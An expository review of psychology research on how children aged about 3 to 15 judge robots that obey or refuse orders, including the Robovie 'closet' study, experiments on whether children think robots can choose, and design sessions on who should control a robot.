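# How Children Judge Obedient and Disobedient Robots, and When They Trust Them

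## Robots, orders and children's moral judgment

For about two decades, psychologists and robotics researchers have asked children whether robots can choose their actions, deserve blame for harm they cause, can be wronged, and should be believed. Most of the children in these studies are between 3 and 15 years old. Orders matter in this research because people build robots to follow them, and children, who often receive orders themselves, have firm views about which ones a person should follow.

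Suppose a child has built a tower out of blocks, and an adult tells a robot to knock it over. Could the robot refuse, and should it? If it knocks the tower over, is the robot to blame, or the adult, or nobody? If it refuses and the adult shuts it in a cupboard as punishment, has the adult wronged the robot or only put away a machine? If the robot later tells the child where the last blue block rolled, will the child believe it?

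No published experiment seems to have compared how children judge a robot that obeys a command and one that refuses it. Researchers have staged related situations, including one in which a robot destroys a tower, and have asked children about people who receive harmful orders. Conclusions about obedient and disobedient robots have to be inferred carefully from these studies, because obedience, compliance with a social rule and accuracy are different things and the studies measure them separately. Obedience is following an instruction from someone with some claim to authority. A robot that waits its turn in a queue complies with a social rule without obeying a command, and one that calls a ball a ball shows only that it knows the word. A robot that destroys a tower on command is obedient but breaks a rule against harm, and it may still name objects accurately.

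### Basic terms

A robot refuses a command when it deliberately decides not to carry it out, not when it stands still because its battery is flat. For a child to think that the tower robot could have refused, the child must believe it had freedom to act otherwise, meaning that it could have done something different. Flanagan and Kushnir (2022), in *Children's Developing Beliefs About Agency and Free Will*, review how this belief develops in judgments of people. Four-year-olds think that a person cannot choose to fly, and they also tend to think that a person cannot choose to break a moral rule. Older children treat keeping the rule as a decision and hold the person responsible for it. So when a four-year-old says that a robot "can't" knock the tower over, the child may well mean that it isn't allowed to.

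A moral agent can do right or wrong and be praised or blamed for it. Something has moral standing if it can be wronged. A newborn baby has moral standing but is not a moral agent. According to *Honest machines?* (Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, 2024), people hold something responsible for wrongdoing when they think it has agency, the capacity to plan and act intentionally, and they empathise with it when they think it has experience, the capacity to sense. A child who thinks that the robot plans but feels nothing could blame it for the tower and see no harm in the cupboard.

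Competence trust, which Hoehl and colleagues call epistemic trust, is reliance on someone's knowledge or skill. It depends largely on whether that person has been right before. Social trust is reliance on someone's goodwill, which a child needs before sharing a secret. A child could go on trusting the tower robot's vocabulary long after ceasing to trust its intentions. Experimenters call a person or robot that gives a child information an informant. Selective trust means believing some informants over others, usually because those informants were right earlier.

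*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, introduced the term "corrigible" to AI safety research. An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, redirect it or shut it down without resisting. Corrigibility differs from obedience. A robot that refuses to knock the tower over but then lets the adult switch it off has disobeyed an order without resisting shutdown.

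### Moral rules and conventional rules

Whether the robot should refuse depends on what kind of rule the order would break. The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed in his social domain theory that children sort rules into domains from an early age. Moral rules forbid harm and unfairness, and apply regardless of what authorities say. Conventional rules, such as those about dress, table manners or how to address a teacher, organise social life and depend on agreement. Children also recognise personal matters, such as choice of friends or hairstyle, which are up to the individual, and prudential matters, which concern a person's own safety.

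*The Coordination of Social Contextual Features in Children's Use of and Reasoning* (Gingo, 2012) sets out a few standard questions that researchers ask to find out how a child classifies a rule. They ask whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it and whether the adults could agree to change the rule, and they may also ask why. Children say that eating with one's hands at the dinner table would be fine without the rule, but that hitting would still be wrong. According to *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction*, three-year-olds already condemn hitting even when a parent or teacher allows it, and give reasons such as "because it hurts".

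Jean Piaget had described children very differently in 1932, after interviewing them about the rules of their games. According to Nobes and Pawson's *Children's Understanding of Social Rules and Social Status* (2003), he concluded that young children regard all rules as sacred and accept adults' rules without question. He thought they come to see rules as agreements only by negotiating with equals, which for games happens at about 12. A child who thought this way would find little to discuss in the tower case, because the adult's word would settle it.

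In *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply Turiel's theory to robots. They reason that any participant can follow a convention, so young children may expect a robot to queue just as a person does. Moral rules are more closely tied to the capacity to suffer, so children may give a human's welfare more weight than a robot's. In the tower case, the obvious victim is the child who built the tower, and the loss is the same whether a person or a machine knocks it over.

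The line between moral and conventional rules is less clear than the definitions suggest. Zeng and colleagues treat jumping a queue as a broken convention, but Gingo used an order to cut in line as a moral case because cutting in is unfair to the children who are waiting. The children in Gingo's study judged that order much as they judged an order to kick someone. The same ambiguity affects experiments with queue-jumping robots. Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich, writing with Haley, Eng and Fessler, argued more broadly that almost all the evidence that people judge harm to be wrong whatever an authority says comes from schoolyard harms. Knocking down a tower is that kind of harm, so the objection hardly applies to the tower case, but it is a reason not to generalize from children's answers to much more serious orders.

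Researchers also disagree about the age at which children distinguish moral from conventional violations. *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions* cites earlier work that puts it at 3 years. In *No Fair!* (2026), however, 70% of four-year-olds said that a moral violation would still not be okay if the teacher allowed it, and 64% said the same of a conventional one, a difference that was not reliable. Most of these children did not defer to the teacher, and they seem to have held on to whatever rule they knew. A four-year-old who rejects a harmful order may also be holding on to a known rule, without yet distinguishing harm from bad manners.

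### Children's views of harmful orders to people

William Damon's interviews in the 1970s are the classic evidence against Piaget. As Gingo recounts, Damon asked children about parents and team captains who order a child to do something wrong. At every age, the children denied that anyone had the authority to order stealing, hitting or lying, though they accepted parents' authority to make many other rules. Marta Laupa and Turiel (1986) asked first, third and fifth graders, roughly 6 to 11 years old, about disobedience. When the children rejected an order as illegitimate, most endorsed disobeying it. Laupa's later work, including a 1994 study, found the same pattern in preschoolers, who judged an authority's order largely by the act it called for.

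There is less evidence on preschoolers, and much of it comes from single stories. A 2019 conference poster, *When Mom is Wrong*, reports a broader test with 57 children aged 4 and 5. They heard about mothers who gave several kinds of order, including one to hit a friend, and judged whether the mother was right to give the order and whether the child should carry it out. The children rejected orders to break moral rules or conventions, and the five-year-olds were less accepting of such orders than the four-year-olds.

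Gingo's own study, later published in a journal as *Children's reasoning about deception and defiance* (2017), reports the most detailed numbers. The 120 children came from a New England suburb, 40 in each of three groups with average ages of about 8, 10 and 12. In each story, a parent or teacher gives a child an order, the child objects, and the adult insists. The child then secretly disobeys and claims to have obeyed. Half the participants heard about parents and half about teachers, and they judged the order, the disobedience and the lie separately.

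| What the adult ordered | Order is all right (parent / teacher) | Disobeying is all right | Lying about it is all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kick a classmate; cut in line | 7% / 7% | 93% / 93% | 30% / 48% |
| Change friends; stop drawing and play soccer | 38% / 32% | 55% / 67% | 20% / 37% |
| Stay off the top of a climbing wall; wear a hat and gloves | 90% / 90% | 13% / 27% | 12% / 12% |

Age made almost no difference to judgments about harmful orders, since at least 90% of every group approved of disobeying them, but it mattered a great deal when the adult interfered in personal matters. At 8, 60% accepted a parent's order about friends or pastimes, and at 12 only 10% did. Only 10% of the eight-year-olds thought it all right to lie about having disobeyed a harmful order, compared with 50% of the twelve-year-olds when the adult was a parent and 65% when it was a teacher. If children hold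 robots to the same standard, the younger ones would probably think less of a robot that refused to touch the tower and then pretended to have obeyed. Gingo's interviewer asked whether disobeying was "all right", so the 93% shows that children think a child may refuse, but not whether they think a child must.

Children are less unanimous when an adult merely permits harm. Tisak, Crane-Ross and colleagues (2000), in *Mothers' and Teachers' Home and School Rules*, told 95 children from preschool to third grade about a mother who allows hitting everywhere and a teacher who forbids it everywhere, and then about the reverse. Asked whom a child should listen to, most chose whichever adult forbade hitting. When the mother allowed it, 83% sided with the teacher at home and 97% at school. The children were also asked whether a mother may allow her child to hit another child at home. Among preschoolers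 94% said no, as did 81% of first graders but only 50% of third graders (about age 9). Tisak and colleagues suggest that third graders understand adults' positions better and therefore grant them more latitude, perhaps as a passing phase. Each child heard about either home or school, so that 50% represents only about eight children. Permission also differs from an order because it leaves the child free not to hit. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that resistance to adults simply grows with age.

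Children also consider rank, at least for conventions. Nobes and Pawson told 129 London children aged 4 to 9 stories in which adults or children invented, broke and changed rules. The participants thought it almost as illegitimate for children to change an adult's rule as to change a moral one. Nobes and Pawson cite a starker result from 1983, in which 89% of children said it was all right to change a conventional rule, but only 7% said that *the children* could get it changed. But children accept orders from a peer, or even from a younger sibling, once an adult has delegated authority to them.

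A robot has no settled rank of this kind. A child may see it as an adult's tool or as something like another child, and that probably affects what the child thinks the robot may refuse to do. The cues people use to judge rank also change with age. In *How do preschoolers and adults ascribe authority?* (2025), preschoolers attributed more authority to taller people, while adults attributed more to a person who refused to help. If the same holds for robots, a small robot that refuses to help might seem more powerful to an adult than to a preschooler.

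In all of these studies, a human receives the order. To apply the results to the tower, one has to assume children think a robot is allowed to refuse, as a child is. They might instead think a machine has to obey, and put all the blame on the adult.

### The robots and who operates them

Two laboratory robots, Nao and Robovie, appear often in this research. Nao, developed by the French company Aldebaran, is a humanoid about 58 centimetres tall. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that its big eyes appeal to children's tendency to look for social partners. Robovie, from the Japanese research institute ATR, moves on wheels and is about 1.2 metres tall, the height of a young schoolchild. At home, children are far more likely to encounter the devices Flanagan and Kushnir list: the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, robot vacuum cleaners, and toys such as Furbys and FurReal pets.

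In many live experiments, a hidden person chooses the robot's words and movements while the child believes it acts alone, a method called "Wizard of Oz". In other experiments, children see a robot only on video or in pictures. In these studies, an autonomous robot is one that experimenters show or describe as acting by itself, and a controlled robot is one shown or described as operated by a person. The labels depend on what the child sees or hears, so a secretly operated Robovie counts as autonomous.

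Whether a robot acts on its own or is controlled by a person affects children's answers. Flanagan and Kushnir report, for instance, that children credited a robot dog with more feeling when it moved by itself than when someone steered it by remote control. Researchers can still use a hidden operator to study what children believe about a robot that seems to decide for itself, but the robot then responds with a person's timing and tact. Video avoids that problem but creates another, because a child risks nothing by trusting a robot on a screen.

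The date of a study matters too. Hoehl and colleagues point out that children and adults may differ because of development, or because people born at different times have had different experience with technology. Children who met Robovie around 2010 had never talked to an Alexa speaker, which Amazon first sold in 2014, while a nine-year-old in 2026 may have talked to one before learning to read.

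## Interviews and design sessions on who should be in charge

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the few experiments in which children watched a robot contest an order. At the University of Washington, 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, met a robot called Robovie and spent about 15 minutes in friendly interaction with it. Robovie shook hands, showed the child coral in an aquarium, and disagreed with the experimenter about where the coral came from until she admitted that it was right. It asked the child to move a ball out of its way. It complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised. After a round of the guessing game I Spy, it asked for a hug. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout, so every child got nearly the same session.

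In the next round, on Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter walked in and told the robot that it was no longer needed and would have to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that Robovie was just a robot and that the game didn't matter to it. Robovie insisted that the game did matter, said that the remark hurt its feelings, and pleaded that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter led it into the closet by the arm.

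Robovie argued against the order but then let the adult put it away. Interviewers afterward asked the children whether people had treated Robovie properly. They didn't ask whether Robovie should have gone without protest, or whether it would have been right to stay where it was. The study therefore provides much evidence about whether children think an order to a robot can be unfair, but very little about whether they think a robot may disobey one.

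### The children's answers about Robovie

The first experimenter interviewed each child for 50 minutes straight after the closet scene. Kahn and colleagues wanted more varied questions than earlier studies had used, because the old ones were hard to interpret. A child who says that it's wrong to throw a robot dog in the garbage may care about the dog, or may only think that throwing away an expensive machine is wasteful. The new interview covered Robovie's mind, its fitness as a friend, and several kinds of moral claim it might have. Toward the end came a science-fiction scenario in which aliens land on an Earth that has robots like Robovie but no people. These are the main results, as percentages of children who gave the answer in brackets:

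| Question | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Robovie intelligent? (yes) | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| Does Robovie have feelings? (yes) | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| Can Robovie be your friend? (yes) | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| Was it all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game? (no) | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| Was it all right to put Robovie in the closet? (no) | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| Can a person own Robovie? (no) | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
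| Can a person sell Robovie? (no) | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
| Should Robovie get pay for teaching all day, every day? (yes) | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| May the aliens make Robovie their maid and worker? (no) | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
| May the aliens sell Robovie? (no) | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| May the aliens crush and recycle Robovie? (no) | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

For comparison, the interviewer also asked about putting a person or a broom in the closet. Of the children, 98% said it would be wrong to do this to a person, and all said it would be fine to do it to a broom. Their answers about Robovie fell about halfway between these two.

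Kahn and colleagues then applied a stricter test from Turiel's theory. To pass, a child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, say that it would still be wrong in a far-off country where people did this to robots all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. For Robovie, 31% passed. When the victim was a person, only 74% passed, although almost everyone thought the act wrong, so the test evidently misses some children who do have moral objections.

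Most children who thought Robovie had suffered an injustice also thought that someone could own it. Kahn and colleagues describe this as granting the robot fair treatment and protection from psychological harm, but not liberty. Many people similarly think it cruel to shut a whimpering dog in a cupboard but see nothing wrong with buying a dog. A child who thinks of Robovie this way would accept that an owner can give it orders but still find some of the orders mean.

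It is unclear how firmly children deny robots liberty, because their answers depended heavily on how the interviewer asked. Only 11% said that a person could not sell Robovie, but 63% said that it would be wrong for the aliens to do so. Kahn and colleagues introduced the aliens to find out what children think robots deserve when no human interests are involved, which may explain some of the gap. But the wording also changed. "Can a person sell Robovie?" can be a question about what is possible or legal, and a nine-year-old is likely to know that shops sell robots. In the alien version, the interviewer asked whether the sale was "all right", after a story in which the aliens had already shut Robovie in a warehouse for two years and put it to work as a maid. The interviewer also likened the warehouse to the closet. Children's moral reservations are probably stronger than the low figures for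 ownership and sale suggest, but weaker than the high alien figures suggest.

The 15-year-olds differed clearly from the two younger groups. On a scale that combined all 14 moral questions, they averaged 5.6, compared with 8.3 for the 9-year-olds and 8.9 for the 12-year-olds. They were also more divided. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the children by their overall pattern of answers, 14 of the 30 fifteen-year-olds fell in the group that gave Robovie moderate to low scores on everything, and 6 in the group that gave it high scores on everything. Kahn and colleagues write that more than half of the 15-year-olds still saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That fits the answers about intelligence, friendship and the interrupted game, but not those about feelings or the closet, where only a minority saw Robovie that way. The study had no adult group, so it can't show whether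 skepticism keeps growing after 15 or peaks in adolescence.

### How far to trust the percentages

With 30 children in a group, chance alone can move a percentage by up to about 18 points in either direction. The drop from 70% to 37% between ages 12 and 15 on the closet question is large enough to take seriously, but the rise from 57% to 70% between ages 9 and 12 could easily be due to chance. For all 90 children the margin is about 10 points, so although 54% objected to the closet, the true share among similar children could be slightly under half. Most of the children were white, and all of them came from one university's pool of volunteers.

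A larger sample wouldn't fix the problem with the script, which had Robovie tell the children what was wrong with the closet before anyone asked them. Robovie complained of unfairness, hurt feelings and fear, and the interviewer later read one of these complaints back word for word and asked the children whether they agreed. Eighty-eight percent did, the highest figure for any of the moral questions. The script may also have influenced the children's reasons. They appealed to fairness much more often for Robovie (35%) than for an imagined person in a similar position (10%), and fairness was the first thing Robovie had brought up. Robovie had also won an argument with the experimenter about coral, which probably made it more credible.

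The study had no comparison group of children who saw Robovie go into the closet without protesting. The broom can't serve as that comparison because it differs from Robovie in many ways besides its silence. Comparing children who saw a silent Robovie with those who saw it protest would show how much of their sympathy came from the protest and how much from the fifteen minutes of friendly company. The study establishes that a charming robot that protests can get roughly half of a group of schoolchildren to say that an adult wronged it, but it doesn't establish a rate for robots in general, especially quiet ones.

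Some features of the interview worked against sympathetic answers. For example, the coders counted hesitant and conditional replies as not siding with Robovie. Most of the children also seem to have believed they were judging an autonomous robot. Near the end, the interviewer told them that another child thought a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, and asked whether that child was right. The other child was right, and agreeing would have been easy, but 81% disagreed, with no difference between the ages.

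### Who should take orders from whom

In the closet study, adults had already decided who was in charge, but more recent researchers have asked children who should be. In *Who's the Boss?*, Pu, Rogers and colleagues (2026) ran a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged 6 to 9 on when a robot should take, share or give up control. They presented the robot as a teacher, a classmate and a mentee (a learner whom the child guides).

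The children generally did not want robots in control. They objected most in areas that adults already regulate and in areas involving their own skill or self-expression. The second objection is similar to how Gingo's older participants rejected adults' orders about friends and pastimes.

The children were more willing to let the robot lead where they felt less competent. They were also more open to robot control where it could replace an adult's, although they thought robots were less legitimate authorities than people. This openness seems to conflict with their resistance in areas that adults regulate. One possible explanation is that a robot that enforces bedtime alongside a parent only adds another boss, while one that replaces the parent may be easier to ignore. If so, some children liked robot authority because they didn't take it very seriously. Pu and colleagues' findings are consistent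 with this explanation but don't establish it.

The children's answers also depended on the robot's role. They granted a teacher robot autonomy, expected a classmate robot to behave as a peer, and expected a mentee robot to defer to them. These expectations follow partly from the meaning of the words, since teachers usually instruct pupils. But they also show that the children, aged six to nine, applied human roles to a machine instead of assuming that every robot does as it is told. In the tower case from the beginning, a child might expect a "helper" robot to knock the blocks down on command and a "teacher" robot to decline. This is a guess, because Pu and colleagues asked about control in daily life, not about orders to do harm.

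Teenagers in another workshop wanted a robot that would overrule them, within limits. For *Robots For Everyday Life*, Ibrahim and Reynolds-Cuéllar (2026) held a three-hour workshop with 14 participants from an after-school program, 13 of high-school age and one aged 18 or over. To avoid steering them, the researchers had them discuss photographs from their own lives, and the difficulties these showed, before anyone mentioned robots. One group, worried about its own screen habits, invented the ScreenLock400, which covers the computer or keyboard after a preset time and uses a wearable tracker to check that the user has walked away. The robot would hold users to their earlier decision even if they later wanted to continue. The participants called being locked out by their own machine "hostile but necessary". They also insisted that the robot control only screen time, and they wanted to be able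 to understand, anticipate and limit what it did.

The ScreenLock400 is the clearest case in these sessions of young people asking for a robot that doesn't give in to them. But it was only one group's idea, and nobody had to use it. A teenager who designs a strict robot on a worksheet may feel differently about it when playing a game late at night.

At home, the robot usually has to answer to a parent as well as the child. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), children tended to imagine the robot as help on demand, while parents worried that it would become too directive or do too much for the child. When one parent repeatedly said no, the robot replied that it couldn't turn off its ability to answer questions, and suggested that the girl try her homework alone first. The girl sighed, asked, "Why do you have to say that?" and pointed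 out that she could still ask Google. The robot had said it was unable to turn the ability off, not that it refused to, and the girl seems to have heard its reply as taking her parent's side.

*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a wider review of research on AI safety for young people, also suggests that children want to keep control. Children who used generative AI for creative work preferred that it offer suggestions and leave the important choices and revisions to them. At school, young people wanted a chance to challenge automated decisions. The review also warns that systems for the home can favor parents' decisions over children's. A child may therefore see a robot that obeys its owner as another way for adults to get what they want.

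Design sessions are good for finding ideas that researchers hadn't thought to ask about. With 14 or 17 participants, they can show that some children hold a view and how those children connect it to other views, but not how common the view is. Children who design together also hear one another's answers, which can influence their own.

### The worry about masters and servants

Even if children want to stay in charge, a robot that always lets them may not be good for them. Kahn and colleagues imagine an eight-year-old whose after-school robot is one of his best friends. It brings him water and switches games whenever he tells it to. They ask whether parents would want the master-servant relationship this might create. If children learn fairness by negotiating with equals, as Piaget thought, a playmate that always gives way teaches them little about fairness, so perhaps a robot should sometimes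 "push back", as Robovie did.

The evidence for this worry is thin. Kahn and colleagues cite research on violent television and video games as a sign that behavior toward technology carries over to people. But that research concerns aggression, and telling a machine to fetch a glass of water isn't aggressive. Their own experiment doesn't test the worry either, because no child in it had the job of giving Robovie orders. Robovie made most of the requests, and the children, if anything, treated it like a guest. Every child moved the ball when Robovie asked, and every child pointed to the coral. More than half didn't correct the mistake about their shoes, and 37% of those later explained that they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward.

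The worry is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to give some families a robot that always complies and others a robot that sometimes declines, then observe some months later how the children speak to siblings and classmates. Neither the closet study nor the design sessions followed children in this way. They do provide a little indirect evidence that children notice servitude, since 72% thought it wrong for the aliens to make Robovie their maid. Pu and colleagues add that children expect different conduct from a classmate robot and a mentee robot, so a habit of commanding one robot might not spread to all robots, let alone to people.

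Kahn and colleagues also see a problem with the remedy, because a robot that protests as Robovie did claims feelings that, in their view, current robots don't have and perhaps never could. They describe a dilemma between robots that let children treat them as objects and robots that pretend to be persons, and admit they have no easy answer. The dilemma seems less severe than they suggest, since a robot can decline to play a fourth round because it is a sister's turn, or because the child's parents have set a limit, without claiming to be hurt. There is some evidence that children's robots can do without such claims. The University of Chicago's *How Chicago Robot Tutors Are Teaching SEL Effectively* reports on classroom robots that gave social and emotional lessons, and the factual ones did as well or better without mimicking emotions. Those lessons don't show whether children would accept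 a refusal from such a matter-of-fact robot.

### Are the children playing along?

All of this assumes that the children meant what they said. Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, argued in a 2008 lecture that people who treat robots socially are engaged in a kind of pretense. He later developed the idea with Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people talk to robots. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) compare a robot to a ventriloquist's dummy. People who chat with a dummy know that it is wood and cloth, and they play along with the character it depicts. Clark and Fischer argue that people who meet a robot likewise keep track of a machine made of metal and plastic, the figure that the machine presents, and the character whom that figure depicts, and that they move between these quickly and without confusion.

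A name like "Robovie" can refer to any of them, and Clark and Fischer think this muddled the interviews. "Does Robovie have feelings?" makes sense as a question about the character, and 60% of the children said yes. "Can a person sell Robovie?" makes sense as a question about the machine, and by their count 89% said yes. That figure includes everyone except the 11% who clearly said no, so some of those children may have hedged. On this account, the children were answering one question about a character and another about a machine, rather than granting a robot some rights and withholding others.

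Clark and Fischer hold that people trace responsibility for a robot back to those who designed, made or own it, much as a customer holds a bakery responsible for its server. If they are right, a child's verdict on a disobedient robot may not show whom the child holds responsible. A child could be furious with the robot character that knocked over the tower and still expect the adult who owns it to help rebuild.

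Kahn and colleagues had already answered Clark's earlier version of the argument. They pointed out that the children kept to their views through an hour-long session in which the interviewer sometimes pressed them for clearer reasons, and that the children's behavior matched what they said. Neither reply is very strong, because children can keep up a game for an hour, and a child who is playing along with a character will naturally shake its hand and hug it.

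Their remaining reply is better and draws on a 2010 dissertation by Rachel Severson, who co-wrote the closet study. She asked 7- and 10-year-olds about a robot dinosaur called Pleo and other things, including a stuffed animal. When a child said that Pleo could feel a touch, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. The answers showed pretense about the stuffed animal but not about Pleo, which is direct evidence against the idea that children treat a robot like any other toy.

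Interviews rely on children knowing what they are doing when they talk about a robot. In *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, Rueben (2023) doubts that people know this reliably. If people's reports of how they see a robot are incomplete or wrong, a child's "no, I'm not pretending" is weaker evidence than it seems. The same doubt applies to every interview in this field, whichever side it supports.

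Ori Friedman and Arber Tasimi accept that people may be playing along when they treat robots as agents, but deny that Clark and Fischer's evidence shows it. In *The second-order problem of other minds* (2023), they note that people buy and sell pets and hold owners liable for the damage pets do, without concluding that pets are depictions of animals. Slaveholders also bought and sold human beings. Willingness to sell something is therefore compatible with believing that it is a real agent with limited abilities or limited moral worth. Friedman and Tasimi think it is easier to detect when people do believe a robot is a real agent. They probably believe this if they show concern for the robot's own sake, and not for the cost of replacing it.

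By that standard, the closet study counts somewhat against the depiction account, since 44% of the children gave reasons about fairness to Robovie or its well-being. But this isn't decisive, because people also make moral judgments about fictional characters. A child can explain why the wolf was wrong to eat the grandmother while knowing that the wolf isn't real. The children's behavior during the scene isn't decisive either. The coders recorded a spoken response from about 4% of them at most, although 58% looked toward the first experimenter. The children could have stayed quiet because they took the scene as a depiction, just as theater audiences don't intervene in a staged murder. But a nine-year-old in a strange laboratory might also not contradict an adult on behalf of another child.

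The comparison with a ventriloquist has a weak point here. Malle and Zhao (2023) separate the claim that robots *are* depictions from the claim that people *see* them as depictions. Robovie was very nearly a puppet, because a hidden person was controlling it, but most of the children denied this when the interviewer suggested it. A ventriloquist's audience knows that the man beside the dummy does the talking, while these children didn't know that a person was controlling the robot. Clark and Fischer can reply that a character may be a depiction even when its audience can't identify who is behind it, and they do say that robots hide their controls. But the less a child knows about the person behind the character, the harder it is to tell whether the child is playing along or believes the character is real.

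Clark and Fischer suppose that children see robots as interactive toys, and note that by 3 or 4 children can switch between directing a make-believe game and acting in it. They also cite evidence that children don't separate fictional worlds the way adults do until 7 or later. They leave open what children understand about robots at each age. The youngest child in the closet study was 9, so its results can't show whether a four-year-old is pretending. *Social robots as social learning partners* (2023) rejects the toy comparison on the grounds that children treat robots as sources of information and learn from them selectively.

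Children may instead see robots as something other than characters or ordinary agents. When the interviewer asked whether Robovie was a living being, 14% of children said yes, 48% said no, and 38% wouldn't choose. "He's like, he's half living, half not," one child explained. Kahn and colleagues speculate that such robots may form a new category of being. Clark and Fischer see no need for a new category, because they would expect children to give such answers about a machine that depicts a living character. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2023) suggest that experience with virtual assistants may lead children and adults to place robots in a category of their own.

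## Experiments on whether children think a robot can choose

How children judge a robot's obedience depends on whether they think it had a choice, whatever kind of thing they take it to be. People don't praise a washing machine for obeying or accuse it of defiance when it doesn't start. A child who thinks of the tower robot in the same way will assume it is broken if it leaves the blocks standing. Philosophers dispute whether responsibility requires that an agent could have acted differently. Flanagan and Kushnir note that some theories of free will focus instead on whether an agent acts on its own intentions or can reason its way to a decision. But psychologists who study children have mostly treated choice as the ability to act differently, and children seem to think about it that way too.

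### How psychologists ask children about choice

The usual questions come from research on people by Tamar Kushnir and her colleagues. An experimenter describes what someone does, asks whether the person "had to" do it or could choose to do something else, and then asks why. In a 2015 study with children aged 4 to 6, 84% of the explanations for a free choice mentioned another possible action, and only 4% cited a general power to decide. Flanagan and Kushnir add that children of different ages and cultures disagree about which actions are free, but almost everywhere researchers have looked, children explain freedom by citing alternatives.

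Young children see fewer free choices than adults do. Four-year-olds think that moral rules leave people no choice, and they think the same of desires and fears. In their view, a person who wants a tasty snack cannot choose not to eat it, and nobody can choose to overcome a strong fear. By 6 or 7, children think that people can weigh one motive against another and decide. So a five-year-old who says that a robot "had to" do something may be judging it as she would judge a person. An experiment on robots therefore needs a human for comparison.

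### A robot, a boy and two games

*Do Children Ascribe the Ability to Choose to Humanoid Robots?* (Flanagan, Rottman and Howard, 2019) made that comparison with 32 children aged 5 to 7. Some watched videos of a robot, and others watched videos of a boy called Billy. The robot was also called Robovie, but it was a toy about 35 centimetres tall, far smaller than the machine in the closet study. A narrator said that Robovie was "programmed" with scientific knowledge and could play science games, and that Billy knew about science because his parents were scientists. Both groups heard that their character only ever played the science game, even when other games were there.

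The children then saw three scenarios, each with a science game and a history game. In one, nothing stood in the way of either game. In another, playing the science game would hurt a playmate's feelings, and in the last the science game was broken. Each time, the children predicted which game the character would play and said whether it "chose to" or "had to" play it. Flanagan and colleagues published charts and significance tests, and the tests imply roughly these counts if 16 children saw each character:

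| Scenario | Predicted the science game (boy / robot) | Said the character "chose to" play the predicted game (boy / robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Both games available | 15 or 16 / 15 or 16 | 11 / 10 |
| Science game would upset a playmate | 1 / 7 | 7 / 6 |
| Science game broken | 0 or 1 / 0 or 1 | 2 / 3 |

Almost all the children expected both characters to stick to science when they could and to switch when the game was broken. Their expectations for the two differed only when a playmate's feelings were at stake. Fifteen of 16 expected Billy to switch games, but only 9 of 16 expected the robot to. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the robot didn't care about moral reasons, or couldn't recognise them. The children had also never seen this robot interact with a person, which left its social abilities unclear.

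Children's answers about choice hardly differ between the boy and the robot, and they don't follow the children's predictions about which game each would play. When the science game was broken, nearly every child expected the robot to go against its programming, and most then said that it had to. A child can evidently expect a robot to do this without thinking that it decided to. When a playmate might be upset, most children also said that both characters "had to" play whichever game the children had predicted, which fits young children's habit of treating moral rules as necessities.

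These results don't show that children this age give a robot as much freedom as a person. When 10 of the 16 children in a group answer "chose to", the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, so the experiment would probably have missed even a fairly large difference between Billy and Robovie. Billy was also introduced as a boy with a very fixed habit. Flanagan and colleagues were surprised that five of the 16 children apparently said he had to play the science game, although nothing prevented him from playing the other one, and they suspect that the introduction was responsible. If Billy had seemed more like an ordinary child, many more children might have said that he chose to play the game than said so about the robot.

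Flanagan and colleagues also suggest that children may be intuitive "compatibilists", people who think a choice can be free even if something determined it in advance. This interpretation holds only if the children took "programmed" to mean that the robot was bound to play science games, and the researchers concede that they don't fully know how the children understood the word. A child who thinks of programming as something like a favorite subject can say the robot chose the science game and have no view about determinism.

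### Where adults and children part

*Constrained Choice* (2021), by the same team, added adults. Its design is so similar to the earlier study's that the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of the children's answers. When nothing moral was at stake, children thought the robot and the boy were similarly free, while adults thought the boy was freer. Flanagan and Kushnir report that when the game was broken, children expected the robot to play something else, but adults did not. The adults seem to have imagined that the robot would keep following its program even when the program no longer made sense.

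In the moral scenario, the playmate disliked science games and cried when she played them. Both age groups regarded the robot as more constrained than the boy, but adults distinguished the two more sharply. Adults expected the boy to spare the girl's feelings and the robot not to, whereas the children again split about evenly on whether the robot would. Around age 6, then, children already suspect that a robot responds less than a person to someone's distress, but many still think it might respond.

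Adults seem to think little about a robot's alternatives unless someone asks about them. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorted explanations of robots' behavior by what they referred to. Many mentioned what the robot perceived, wanted or thought, but very few mentioned choice, and only two explicitly mentioned something else the robot might have done. The contrast with the 84% in Kushnir's study is large, but the comparison is not quite fair because the children there were explaining their answers to a direct question about choice.

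### Alexa, Roomba and Nao

In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) studied a wider range of ages than the game experiments and included devices that children are more likely to own than a humanoid robot. They interviewed 127 children aged 4 to 11 about an Alexa speaker, a Roomba vacuum cleaner and the humanoid robot Nao. Each child watched a short video of all three, in which the Roomba turned when it met furniture, Alexa answered a man's questions, and Nao recited lines from a film with gestures. About 82% of the children already knew Alexa and 69% knew Roomba, but only 11% knew Nao.

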